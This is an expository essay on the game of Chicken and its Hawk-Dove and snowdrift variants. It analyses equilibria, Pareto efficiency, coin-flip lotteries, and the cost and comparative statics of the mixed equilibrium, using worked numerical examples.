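# Pareto efficiency in the game of Chicken, and the mixed equilibrium as a benchmark for cooperation

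## The game of Chicken and the ideas needed to analyse it

Chicken is a game for two players in which each wants the other to give way, and both suffer most if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves loses face, one who drives straight while the other swerves wins, and if neither swerves they crash. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, use the contest as a model of conflicts in which backing down is bad but it is much worse if neither side does.

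Economists and political scientists mostly call the game Chicken. Biologists call it Hawk-Dove, after a story about animals competing for a territory or a mate. A third name, the snowdrift game, comes from a story about two stranded motorists who each hope the other will shovel. MathWorld's *Chicken Game* lists all three names for the game.

In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959) compared the nuclear stand-off between East and West to the drivers' contest. He was criticising the policy that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, called brinkmanship. In Russell's description, each driver keeps the wheels on one side of the car on the white line, and whoever leaves the line first is held in contempt. Russell complained that people who think the drivers decadent praise their own statesmen as wise and brave for the same behaviour, although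 the statesmen risk hundreds of millions of lives besides their own.

### Payoffs

Russell's comparison has no numbers in it. To analyse the game, theorists simplify the story so that each player chooses once between two actions, without seeing the other's choice. To *yield* is to give way, and to *dare* is to refuse to. This leaves out a good deal, since real drivers and governments watch each other throughout the confrontation, but it isolates the problem.

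With two actions each there are four possible outcomes, and from one player's side four payoffs. The usual letters come from work on a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) spells them out: T is the temptation, for daring against a player who yields; R is the reward, when both yield; S is the sucker's payoff, for yielding to a player who dares; and P is the punishment, when both dare. In Chicken the order is

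T > R > S > P.

Each inequality in that chain describes a player's preference. T > R means that a player who expects the other to yield would rather dare. S > P means that a player who expects the other to dare would rather yield. R > S means that a player who yields would like the other to yield too. The first two inequalities alone would only make the players want to avoid choosing the same action. R > S also gives each player a reason to push the other into yielding.

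Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, ran a laboratory experiment on a version of Chicken with T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0. This game is the running example. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

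A payoff measures how much a player wants an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. For example, a driver who yields to a darer gets 3, which already includes any dread of being jeered at. If both players yield, each gets 7. Either could get 9 by daring instead, a gain of 2, but this would lower the other player's payoff by 4. A player facing a darer is still better off yielding for 3 than daring for 0, because if both dare they crash, which is the worst result for both.

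### Best responses and the pure equilibria

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In the running example, the best response to yielding is to dare (9 rather than 7), and the best response to daring is to yield (3 rather than 0). So a player in Chicken does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no single action is best whatever the other player does.

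A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing their choice alone. The idea comes from John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). In Nash's terms, one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a combination that counters itself.

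To find the equilibria among the four cells of the table, take each cell and ask whether either player would want to leave it.

- Both dare (0, 0). Player 1 could switch to yielding and get 3 instead of 0. Not an equilibrium.
- Player 1 dares, player 2 yields (9, 3). Player 1 would drop from 9 to 7 by yielding. Player 2 would drop from 3 to 0 by daring. Neither wants to move, so this is an equilibrium.
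- Player 1 yields, player 2 dares (3, 9). The same reasoning holds with the players swapped, so this is an equilibrium as well.
- Both yield (7, 7). Player 1 could switch to daring and get 9 instead of 7. Not an equilibrium.

That argument used only two inequalities, T > R and S > P. Whatever the exact numbers, every game of Chicken therefore has these two *pure equilibria*, in which one player dares and the other yields. Player 2 may be unhappy with a payoff of 3, but can't get more by changing only their own move.

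In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Nash pointed out that this need not hold in other games. In Chicken, player 1's payoff is three times as high in one equilibrium as in another. Both players would like to settle on an equilibrium, but they prefer different ones.

### Playing by chance

So far each player has used a *pure strategy*, a definite choice of one action. A *mixed strategy* leaves the choice to chance, with set probabilities: dare one time in four, for instance. Once chance comes in, players need a way to value a gamble, and the standard one is the *expected payoff*, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. At this point the sizes of the numbers start to matter as well as their order. (If the payoffs are sums of money, this treats the players as risk neutral,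 meaning that they value a gamble at its average and no less. Duffy and Feltovich make that assumption about their game.)

Suppose player 2 dares with probability 1/4. Then player 1's expected payoffs are

- from daring: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 9 = 6.75
- from yielding: 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 7 = 6

and daring is the best response. If player 2 dares with probability 1/2 instead, daring brings player 1 an expected 4.5 and yielding brings 5, so the best response is to yield. The more often an opponent dares, the less it pays to dare back.

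Some rate of daring between 1/4 and 1/2 therefore leaves the opponent indifferent between the two actions. If both players dare at that rate, neither gains by changing, so this is a third equilibrium, called the *mixed equilibrium*. Unlike the two pure equilibria, it is symmetric between the players.

In the mixed equilibrium, the players' random choices must be independent. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, based the theory on the assumption that each participant acts without collaboration. The players have no agreement and no common signal, so both may dare on the same occasion.

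### Comparing outcomes

An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. To judge how good an outcome is for the players, economists use a comparison named after Vilfredo Pareto. One outcome *Pareto-dominates* another if it makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. In the running example, every other outcome dominates the crash, because even a player who yields alone gets 3 instead of 0. Neither mutual yielding (7, 7) nor the pure equilibrium at (9, 3) dominates the other, because player 1 prefers the equilibrium and player 2 prefers mutual yielding.

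Pareto dominance does not rank these two outcomes by their totals, 14 points against 12, because adding payoffs assumes that a point to player 1 is worth the same as a point to player 2, and nothing in the table establishes that. Many pairs of outcomes therefore stay unranked. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no feasible alternative dominates it, so an efficient outcome may still be very unequal.

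### Hawks, doves and snowdrifts

The biological version of the game began with the question of why animals hold back in fights. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers together but do not attack when an opponent turns and exposes its side. Biologists usually explained such behaviour as being for the good of the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, thought that selection between groups was too weak to explain this restraint alone, and asked whether it could benefit the individual animal.

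They programmed five fighting strategies into a computer and simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. A win scored 60 and a serious injury −100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. "Hawk" always fights dangerously, until it is injured or its opponent retreats. "Mouse" never fights dangerously, and runs as soon as it meets a dangerous attack. In a population of Hawks, Mice did better than Hawks, so all-out aggression was not stable. The paper has no "Dove" and no two-by-two table, but the average payoffs for Hawk and Mouse form a game of Chicken, with T > R > S > P. Hawk averaged 80 against Mouse, two Mice got 29 each, Mouse got 19.5 against Hawk, and two Hawks got −19.5 each.

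Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set out the now-standard compact form of the game. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove displays but retreats if the opponent escalates. An injury reduces an animal's payoff by C (D in the original paper). Each cell below gives the payoff to the animal named on the left; the opponent's payoff follows by symmetry.

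| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal plays hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Animal plays dove** | 0 | V/2 |

A hawk takes the whole prize, worth V, from a dove, who gets nothing but is unhurt. Two doves each have an even chance of the prize, which averages V/2. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning V or being injured and losing C, which averages (V − C)/2. So T = V, R = V/2, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2. The first three are in the order Chicken requires, T > R > S, for any positive V. P is below S only if C is greater than V. With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoffs are 4, 2, 0 and −3.

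The payoffs here are changes in an animal's expected number of offspring. The animals don't have to reason about which strategy to use because, as Maynard Smith (1989) put it in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, "natural selection replaces reason". Animals whose strategies have higher payoffs leave more descendants.

If C drops below V, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. With V = 4 and C = 2, two fighting hawks get 1 each on average, more than the 0 a dove gets against a hawk, so escalating is the best response to a hawk as well as to a dove. The payoff order is now T > R > P > S, and the only equilibrium is for both players to escalate. Maynard Smith and Parker reach the same result for populations, where contestants always escalate when the prize outweighs the injury.

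When C = V, a player facing a hawk gets 0 whether it plays hawk or dove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this tie as a weak Prisoner's Dilemma and treats mutual defection as its only equilibrium, which seems to be a mistake. A dove facing a hawk would gain nothing by switching, and the hawk would lose by switching, so the two unequal outcomes are also equilibria, though fragile ones.

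The same switch can describe what Russell feared most. He expected that the leaders of both sides would sooner or later dread losing face more than annihilation. S would then be lower than P, so the two governments would no longer be playing Chicken, and neither would have any reason to swerve.

In the snowdrift game, the players share work, whereas the animals competed for a prize. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, describe two people in a car stuck behind a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and clearing the road takes effort c, with b greater than c. If both shovel, they split the work. If only one shovels, both still get home. If neither does, they stay stuck.

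| | Shovel | Stay in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | b − c/2, b − c/2 | b − c, b |
| **Stay in the car** | b, b − c | 0, 0 |

Shovelling corresponds to yielding, and staying in the car corresponds to daring. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0, which are in the Chicken order when b > c. With b = 10 and c = 4, they are 10, 8, 6 and 0. Neither person threatens the other, and if both stay in the car they spend a cold night there rather than crash, but the best responses and pure equilibria are the same as for the two drivers. The condition b > c corresponds to C > V for the animals. If c were greater than b, a person would do better to stay in the car than to shovel alone.

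These two families are narrower than Chicken in general, because in both matrices R lies exactly halfway between T and S. In the running example, the halfway point is 6 and mutual yielding gives 7. *Entanglement gives rise to Pareto optimality in the generalised quantum Hawk-Dove Game* (Lindsell and Wiesner, 2014) starts from a classical version in which two doves also lose a little payoff for the time they spend displaying, which puts R below the halfway point. All these games have the same pure equilibria. They differ in whether both yielding gives the players a higher, equal or lower average payoff than splitting the two unequal outcomes evenly between them, so an efficiency claim about one game may fail in another.

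### What counts as cooperation

Iyer and Killingback define a social dilemma as a game with at least one socially inefficient equilibrium, in which no player has a reason to change strategy although another outcome would leave everyone better off. Chicken has three equilibria, which need to be assessed separately for how much payoff is lost and who bears the loss. In the two pure equilibria, the players avoid the crash, but one receives three times as much as the other. The mixed equilibrium gives both players the same expected payoff, but Duffy and Feltovich call it inefficient.

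It is also harder to choose a baseline for cooperation in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a purely self-interested player never cooperates, so the natural baseline is zero and any cooperation needs explaining. In Chicken, a self-interested player yields if the opponent is likely enough to dare, so a player who yields may be generous or merely frightened. We can therefore learn little about cooperation from how often people yield until we know how often self-interested players, choosing independently, would yield.

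## Which outcomes of Chicken are Pareto efficient

Both pure equilibria of Chicken are Pareto efficient, whatever the exact payoffs. In the equilibrium where player 1 dares and player 2 yields, player 1 gets T, the highest payoff in the game. Every other cell of the table gives player 1 less, so moving to one can't be a Pareto improvement, however much player 2 would gain. The same argument applies to the other equilibrium with the players swapped.

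Lotteries don't change this. A lottery here is any rule that picks among the four outcomes with set probabilities, such as tossing a coin that both players can see. Since no payoff is larger than T, a player's expected payoff equals T only if every outcome with a positive chance gives that player T. Only one outcome gives player 1 T, so any lottery that might pick a different outcome lowers player 1's expected payoff below T. In the running example, a lottery with a 99% chance of (9, 3) and a 1% chance of (7, 7) lowers it from 9 to 8.98.

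The crash is inefficient in any game of Chicken, because S > P and so both players do better in every other outcome. Any lottery that sometimes ends in a crash is also inefficient, since moving the crash's probability to any other outcome would raise both players' expected payoffs. The mixed equilibrium is therefore inefficient, because both players sometimes dare at once.

### Mutual yielding

None of the other three pure outcomes Pareto dominates mutual yielding. Moving to either pure equilibrium lowers one player's payoff from R to S, and moving to the crash hurts both players. But a lottery over the pure outcomes can sometimes give both players a higher expected payoff than mutual yielding.

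Mutual yielding can be compared with a *coin flip*, a lottery in which player 1 dares and player 2 yields on heads, and they swap roles on tails. Each player gets T or S with equal probability, so the expected payoff is (T + S)/2. In the running example this is 6, so both players prefer mutual yielding, which gives them 7. If T rises from 9 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still Chicken, but the coin flip now gives each player an expected payoff of 7.5, so mutual yielding is no longer efficient.

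Could some cleverer lottery beat mutual yielding even when the coin flip doesn't? Adding up the two players' payoffs shows that none can. The totals in the four cells are 2R, T + S, T + S and 2P. If 2R is at least T + S, no cell has a total above 2R, so no lottery has an expected total above 2R either. A lottery that gave one player more than R and the other no less would need a total above 2R. Mutual yielding is therefore efficient exactly when

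2R ≥ T + S.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same condition for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The condition also applies to Chicken because the proof requires only that P be lower than R.

Published examples of Chicken differ on whether mutual yielding gives a higher average payoff than tossing a coin to decide who dares. In "Strong Chicken", a game in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (2012), the coin toss does better, because one player daring and the other yielding brings 10 + 1 points, against 4 + 4 for mutual yielding. Mutual yielding does better in a game from Szopa's *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* (2021), where T = 5, R = 4, S = 1 and P = 0.

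| Game | R | Coin flip, (T + S)/2 | Is mutual yielding efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| Running example with T = 12 | 7 | 7.5 | No |
| Szopa's game | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Strong Chicken | 4 | 5.5 | No |
| Hawk-Dove with V = 4, C = 10 | 2 | 2 | Yes, tied with the coin flip |

The same tie holds in every standard Hawk-Dove game and every snowdrift game, where R is halfway between T and S, but a small change in payoffs can break it. In Lindsell and Wiesner's version, where two doves lose a little payoff by displaying, mutual yielding is no longer efficient.

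Szopa also analyses two cars meeting at a crossroads. A driver who crosses alone gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0 whatever the other does, and each gets −10 if they collide. Here R = S, so this is a borderline case of Chicken. Both drivers stopping is Pareto inefficient even without a lottery, because letting one car through helps its driver and leaves the other no worse off. Flipping a coin to decide who crosses gives each driver an expected payoff of 1/2, and Szopa compares this to a traffic light.

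A coin flip needs a coin that both players can see. When 2R is less than T + S, though, players can beat mutual yielding even by randomising privately. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) works out what happens if both players must use the same probability: always yielding is best for them when 2R ≥ T + S, and otherwise they do better by sometimes daring. With T = 12, if each player dares with probability q, each expects

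7 + q − 8q².

This is highest at q = 1/16, where it comes to about 7.03. The gain over 7 is tiny compared with what the coin brings, because players who dare independently sometimes crash. (Nor is it an equilibrium. Against someone who dares only one time in sixteen, the best response is to dare.)

### Before and after the coin lands

In the running example, both possible results of the coin flip are efficient, but the coin flip itself is inefficient because it gives each player an expected payoff of 6, when mutual yielding would give each 7. Economists call the first judgement *ex post*, because it considers what each player ends up with, and the second *ex ante*, because it considers expected payoffs before chance has settled who does what. Both players would agree to switch to mutual yielding before the toss, but once the coin has landed on heads, player 1 has 9 and would refuse.

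*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) defines a lottery as ex post efficient if it gives positive probability only to Pareto-optimal outcomes, and as ex ante efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Ex ante efficiency is the stricter test. In one of the paper's examples, five people each approve or disapprove of each of four outcomes, all of which are Pareto optimal. A coin flip between two of the outcomes gives four people an even chance of an outcome they approve of, and the fifth no chance. A coin flip between the other two gives all five an even chance, so the first coin flip is ex post efficient but not ex ante efficient.

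Their version of the ex ante test uses only how players rank the outcomes, not payoff numbers. One lottery beats another for a player only if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that outcome or a better one. By this test the coin flip and mutual yielding are unranked in every game of Chicken, since the coin flip gives a higher chance of the top outcome but a lower chance of getting at least the second-best. Whether some lottery is better for both players than mutual yielding therefore depends on how much they want each outcome, not just on the order T > R > S > P.

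We don't need to know whether one player wants it more than the other does. The ex ante test compares player 1's 7 with player 1's own 6, and player 2's 7 with player 2's own 6. Suppose we rewrite player 2's payoffs on a scale ten times as large, so that the running example's outcomes become (0, 0), (9, 30), (3, 90) and (7, 70). Nothing about player 2's preferences has changed. The coin flip now gives (6, 60), which is still worse for both than (7, 70). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version of the condition that works for any pair of scales:

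(T₁ − R₁)(T₂ − R₂) ≤ (R₁ − S₁)(R₂ − S₂),

where the subscripts mark whose payoff it is. Each side multiplies one of player 1's differences by one of player 2's, so stretching player 2's scale stretches both sides equally. In the running example the condition reads 4 ≤ 16, and on the new scale 40 ≤ 160.

### Efficiency, total payoff and equality

The totals do change. Mutual yielding has the highest total on the original scale, but on the new one it has 77 and the equilibrium in which player 2 dares has 93. (The proof above also added payoffs, but only as arithmetic. On the stretched scale one would first divide player 2's payoffs by ten, and the conclusion would be the same.)

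Pareto efficiency, the highest total and equality are separate standards in Chicken, though people often confuse them. On the original scale, and assuming that points are comparable, mutual yielding in the running example meets all three. The pure equilibria are efficient, but they are unequal and have a lower total. The crash is equal but leaves both players with nothing. With T = 12, the pure equilibria have the highest total, 15 against 14 for mutual yielding, but are more unequal than before. Mutual yielding is then still equal but no longer efficient.

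Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, object to maximizing the total as a team's goal because it can require one member to sacrifice everything for another. In their example, a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could get 2 points, but the total is highest when one gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The total also doesn't reflect how points are distributed, since (9, 3) and (6, 6) both add up to 12. Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, calls this indifference to distribution the most disturbing feature of utilitarianism.

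The highest total and Pareto efficiency do coincide in one situation, when players can pay each other. Suppose the points are money and player 2 can make a binding offer of 3 points to player 1 for yielding. If both then yield, they end up with 10 and 4, so both do better than with the 9 and 3 of the pure equilibrium. That equilibrium is no longer efficient because the players have more options. As Szopa notes, an outcome that is Pareto optimal in one set of options need not be so in a larger set. Chicken as usually defined has no such payments, and Karpus and Radzvilas point out that if players could share their gains, the game would have to include sharing among its strategies.

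The coin flip is equal ex ante, with an expected payoff of 6 each, but unequal ex post, with payoffs of 9 and 3. Under expected utility theory, the equal chance has no value in itself, because someone who finds two results equally good should be indifferent to tossing a coin between them. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* discusses a counterexample due to Diamond and Machina, in which a parent with one indivisible treat and two children strictly prefers to toss a coin. Many people would agree with the parent, though perhaps not consistently. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the option with fair chances beforehand and then switch to the one with the fairer outcome.

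### Equilibria that are efficient anyway

Most people would call mutual yielding the cooperative outcome, but it is not an equilibrium. The pure equilibria of Chicken are still Pareto efficient, unlike the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interest leads to an inefficient result. If player 1 abandons mutual yielding and dares while player 2 still yields, the new outcome is efficient because any change from it would make player 1 worse off.

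Someone who calls that outcome inefficient may mean that its total payoff is lower. In the running example it is lower by 2 points, which is a reasonable complaint if the players' points are comparable. With T = 12, however, the total would be higher.

The coin flip is a more useful standard for judging equilibrium play. It treats the players alike, never ends in a crash, and uses only outcomes from which neither player would want to deviate unilaterally. When independent players each expect less than (T + S)/2, as in the mixed equilibrium of the running example (5.4 against 6), both could do better by following the coin flip, without either having to resist the temptation to dare.

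### Is an unequal outcome cooperation?

Whether (9, 3) should count as cooperation is a harder question, and efficiency doesn't answer it.

One reason to say yes is that the players have solved a real problem, since they wanted different equilibria and failing to settle on either could have left them both with nothing. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy to test how well language models cooperate, takes this view. In one simplified position, two players border the same neutral province and only one of them can have it. There are two efficient equilibria, one favouring each player, and selecting neither is inefficient. The paper predicts that players with high cooperative capabilities will negotiate their way to one of the two equilibria.

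The case against (9, 3) starts with a test of mutual benefit that Karpus and Radzvilas describe, proposed by the economist Robert Sugden. Each player must receive at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did, and each player's participation must be necessary for the payoffs. In the running example, a player can guarantee 3 by yielding. The yielder receives exactly 3 at (9, 3), so the outcome just meets the first requirement. It seems to fail the second, since the yielder would have had at least 3 whatever the darer did. If both players yield, each gets 4 points more than the guarantee and needs the other to yield to get them.

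*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) offers another test, which counts an efficient outcome as unreasonable if no impartial welfare function would prefer it. A welfare function scores outcomes, and an impartial one gives the same score when the players swap places. Three familiar ones, the sum of the payoffs, their product and the smaller of the two, all rank (7, 7) above (9, 3). With T = 12, the sum ranks the unequal outcome higher, but the other two still rank mutual yielding higher. Every impartial function scores the two pure equilibria equally in either game, because they are mirror images.

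Much of the disagreement is about which outcome to use as the starting point. Both players do better at (9, 3) than in the crash, but compared with mutual yielding, player 1 gains 2 points and player 2 loses 4. In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2022) study players who may not harm each other, where harm means a loss relative to some reference outcome. They prove that every Pareto-efficient outcome can result from such play, given a suitable reference outcome. A ban on harm therefore doesn't exclude (9, 3) until the players agree on what they were entitled to at the start.

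Whether an outcome counts as cooperation also seems to depend on how the players reached it. Most people would say that two drivers who toss a coin for the right of way and keep to the result have cooperated, even though one of them gets a payoff of 3. The payoffs would be the same if one driver had frightened the other off the road.

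## The mixed equilibrium: how often players crash and what it costs

In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares at the rate that leaves the other indifferent, which in the running example is somewhere between 1/4 and 1/2. Two differences between payoffs are enough to find it:

a = T − R and b = S − P.

Against a player who yields, daring brings a more than yielding does. Against a player who dares, yielding brings b more than daring does. In the running example a = 9 − 7 = 2 and b = 3 − 0 = 3. (This b has nothing to do with the b of the snowdrift game.)

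### Finding the rate

Suppose player 2 yields with probability y. If player 1 dares rather than yields, player 1 gains a with probability y and loses b with probability 1 − y. The expected gain and the expected loss cancel when ya = (1 − y)b, which gives

y = b/(a + b).

In the running example, y = 3/5, so player 2 yields 60% of the time and dares 40%. Player 1 then expects 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4 from daring and 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 from yielding. The game is symmetric, so player 1 must also yield 60% of the time to leave player 2 indifferent. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

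The mixed equilibrium is the only one in which either player randomises. A player who randomises must be indifferent between the two actions, because otherwise they would always choose the better one. This requires the opponent to yield with probability b/(a + b). Since that probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the opponent is also randomising, and the same argument determines the first player's probability of yielding. Chicken therefore has exactly three equilibria, two pure and one mixed.

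In this formula, player 2's rate depends only on player 1's payoffs, not on player 2's own, because it is the rate that makes player 1 indifferent. This explains most of the strange predictions below, though not why anyone would choose a rate this way.

Because the two players randomise independently, the chance of each outcome is a product of their separate probabilities.

| Outcome | Probability | Average payoff per player |
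|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 7 |
| One dares, the other yields | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% | 6 |
| Crash | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 0 |

About one meeting in six ends in a crash. Each player's expected payoff, v, is easiest to calculate from the payoffs for yielding:

v = yR + (1 − y)S = (bR + aS)/(a + b).

With the numbers of the running example this is (3 × 7 + 2 × 3)/5 = 5.4.

In the standard Hawk-Dove game, with a prize worth V and an injury costing C, a = V/2 and b = (C − V)/2. The formulas simplify to

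- probability of daring: V/C
- expected payoff: (V/2)(1 − V/C).

With V = 4 and C = 10, each animal dares 40% of the time and expects a payoff of 1.2, while two doves would get 2 each. In the snowdrift game, with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, each motorist shovels 75% of the time, so nobody shovels one time in sixteen, and each expects a payoff of 7.5.

Lindsell and Wiesner analyze a version of Hawk-Dove in which two doves that meet also lose d each by displaying. The equilibrium probability of daring becomes (V + 2d)/(C + 2d), in the notation used here. In their example, V = 50, C = 100 and d = 10, so each animal dares 58% of the time and has an expected payoff of 6.25. If d were 0, each would dare 50% of the time and expect 12.5. A small loss that affects only pairs of doves thus halves the equilibrium payoff, because it makes meetings between doves both less valuable and rarer.

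### What the mixed equilibrium costs

The mixed equilibrium payoff v is a weighted average of R and S with positive weights, so it is strictly between S and R. Mutual yielding gives each player R, so it Pareto-dominates the mixed equilibrium in every game of Chicken, including those where mutual yielding is itself inefficient.

Neither pure equilibrium Pareto-dominates the mixed equilibrium. Moving from the mixed equilibrium to (9, 3) raises the darer's payoff from 5.4 to 9 but lowers the yielder's from 5.4 to 3. The yielder would lose from this move in any game of Chicken, because S is always less than v. So a player who expects to yield in a pure equilibrium has a reason to prefer the mixed equilibrium, even with its risk of a crash.

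Compared with mutual yielding, each player in the running example loses 7 − 5.4 = 1.6. This loss has two parts:

- Crashes happen 16% of the time and cost each player 7, which comes to 1.12.
- One-sided outcomes happen 48% of the time and cost each player 1 on average, since the darer and the yielder average 6 rather than 7. This comes to 0.48.

Crashes cause 70% of the loss, although one-sided outcomes happen three times as often. In the standard Hawk-Dove game, crashes cause all of it, because a hawk and a dove average the same payoff as two doves. If T is 12 in the running example, one-sided outcomes average 7.5, slightly more than mutual yielding. Crashes then lower each player's expected payoff by 2.73 and one-sided outcomes raise it by 0.23, for a net loss of 2.5.

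### Why the players yield too rarely

At the mixed equilibrium, a player can yield more often without lowering their own average payoff, and doing so raises the other player's. Suppose player 1 always yields while player 2 still yields 60% of the time. Player 1 still averages 5.4, because both actions are worth 5.4 when player 2 yields at that rate. Player 2 now gets 7 when yielding and 9 when daring, which averages 7.8, a gain of 2.4.

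An equilibrium requires only that neither player can improve their own payoff by changing strategy alone, so player 1 doesn't have to consider the effect on player 2. Economists call an effect on someone else that the person deciding doesn't take into account an externality. When player 1 switches from daring to yielding, player 2's payoff rises by R − S = 4 if player 2 is yielding and by T − P = 9 if player 2 is daring. Both differences are positive in every game of Chicken. At the equilibrium rates they average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, so each extra percentage point of yielding raises the other player's expected payoff by 0.06.

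The generous arrangement wouldn't last if each player cared only about their own payoff. If player 1 always yields, player 2 does best to dare every time, and they end up at the pure equilibrium where player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 9.

Now suppose that both players change their rates together. If each yields with probability y, each expects

u(y) = 12y − 5y².

At y = 0.6, each player's expected payoff is 5.4 and is rising at a rate of 6, the same rate as before. Each player is indifferent between yielding and not yielding at this point, so the whole rise comes from the other player's change. If both yielded 70% of the time, each would get 5.95, and the payoff keeps rising until it reaches 7 when both always yield.

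A similar proof works for any game of Chicken. The coefficient of y² is always −(a + b), which is negative, so the curve bends downwards. Its slope at the equilibrium rate is positive, and its value at y = 1 is R, which is higher than v. Any shared rate of yielding above the equilibrium rate is therefore better for both players than the equilibrium. The equilibrium is especially far from the best shared rate when T = 12. The best shared rate of daring is then 1 in 16, but in equilibrium each player dares 5 times in 8, ten times as often.

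### Comparison with the coin flip

The coin flip usually, but not always, gives the players more than the mixed equilibrium does (6 against 5.4 in the running example).

If mutual yielding is no better than the coin flip (R ≤ (T + S)/2), the mixed equilibrium is worse than the coin flip, because v is less than R. This covers every standard Hawk-Dove game and every snowdrift game, since R is exactly halfway between T and S in both.

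If R is above the halfway point, as in the running example, the answer depends on how often the players yield. The mixed equilibrium sometimes produces mutual yielding, which the coin flip never does, and this can outweigh the crashes. Writing v as S + y(R − S) and comparing it with (T + S)/2, we find that the mixed equilibrium is better when

y > (T − S)/(2(R − S)).

With T = 9, R = 7 and S = 3, the right-hand side is 6/8, so players must yield more than 75% of the time for the mixed equilibrium to beat the coin flip. They yield exactly 75% of the time when b = 6, which means P = −3, and both arrangements then give each player an expected payoff of 6. If P is any lower, the mixed equilibrium gives more than the coin flip, even though only the mixed equilibrium includes crashes.

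*Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes* (Santa-Barbara, 1972), a psychology thesis, illustrates Chicken with a game that happens to be on this boundary. The payoffs are T = 10, R = 5, S = −10 and P = −20. At the mixed equilibrium, each player yields two times in three and has an expected payoff of 0, the same as from the coin flip. Both players yield four times in nine, and they crash one time in nine.

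### A worse crash

Players do better in the mixed equilibrium as P falls, because a worse crash makes daring riskier and so lowers the equilibrium rate of daring. This happens even though a worse crash makes one of the four outcomes worse for both players and improves none of the others. The table shows both effects in the running example when only P changes. Its last column gives the payoff if both players kept daring 40% of the time whatever the value of P.

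| P | Each yields | One dares alone | Crash | Equilibrium payoff | Payoff if both still dare 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 44% | 44% | 4.33 | 5.72 |
| 0 | 60% | 48% | 16% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| −3 | 75% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 6 | 4.92 |
| −15 | 90% | 18% | 1% | 6.6 | 3 |

When P falls from 0 to −15, the probability of a crash drops from 16% to 1% and each player's expected payoff rises from 5.4 to 6.6. A crash now leaves each player 22 points worse off than mutual yielding, up from 7, but crashes are so rare that the expected loss from them falls from 1.12 to 0.22. A crash requires both players to dare, so its probability is the square of the probability that each player dares. As b grows, the probability of a crash shrinks faster than the loss from a crash grows, and v approaches R.

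A milder crash has the opposite effect. At P = 2, crashing is nearly as good as yielding to a player who dares, so both players dare two-thirds of the time and each has an expected payoff of only 4.33.

Raising T, like raising P, lowers the equilibrium payoff. When T rises from 9 to 12, the best payoff in the game increases, but the equilibrium payoff falls from 5.4 to 4.5 because the players yield only 37.5% of the time. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* examines the limit in which T grows without bound and both players dare almost every time. Their expected payoffs then approach S, which is 3 here, rather than the crash payoff of 0, because the rare chance to dare alone is worth so much.

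So raising T or P hurts both players by making daring more attractive, while making yielding more attractive helps them both. If a player who yields to a darer gets 4 rather than 3, the equilibrium payoff rises from 5.4 to 6. If mutual yielding is worth 8 rather than 7, the equilibrium payoff rises to 6.75, a gain of 1.35 from a 1-point increase.

The result for P supports more destructive weapons in the nuclear stand-off that Russell compared to Chicken only if we ignore the people who are not players, who were Russell's main concern. It also requires the players to dare much less often. With P = −15, players who cut their daring from 40% to 25% would get 5.25 each, less than the 5.4 they got when the crash was mild. They would have to dare less than about 24% of the time to be better off with the worse crash.

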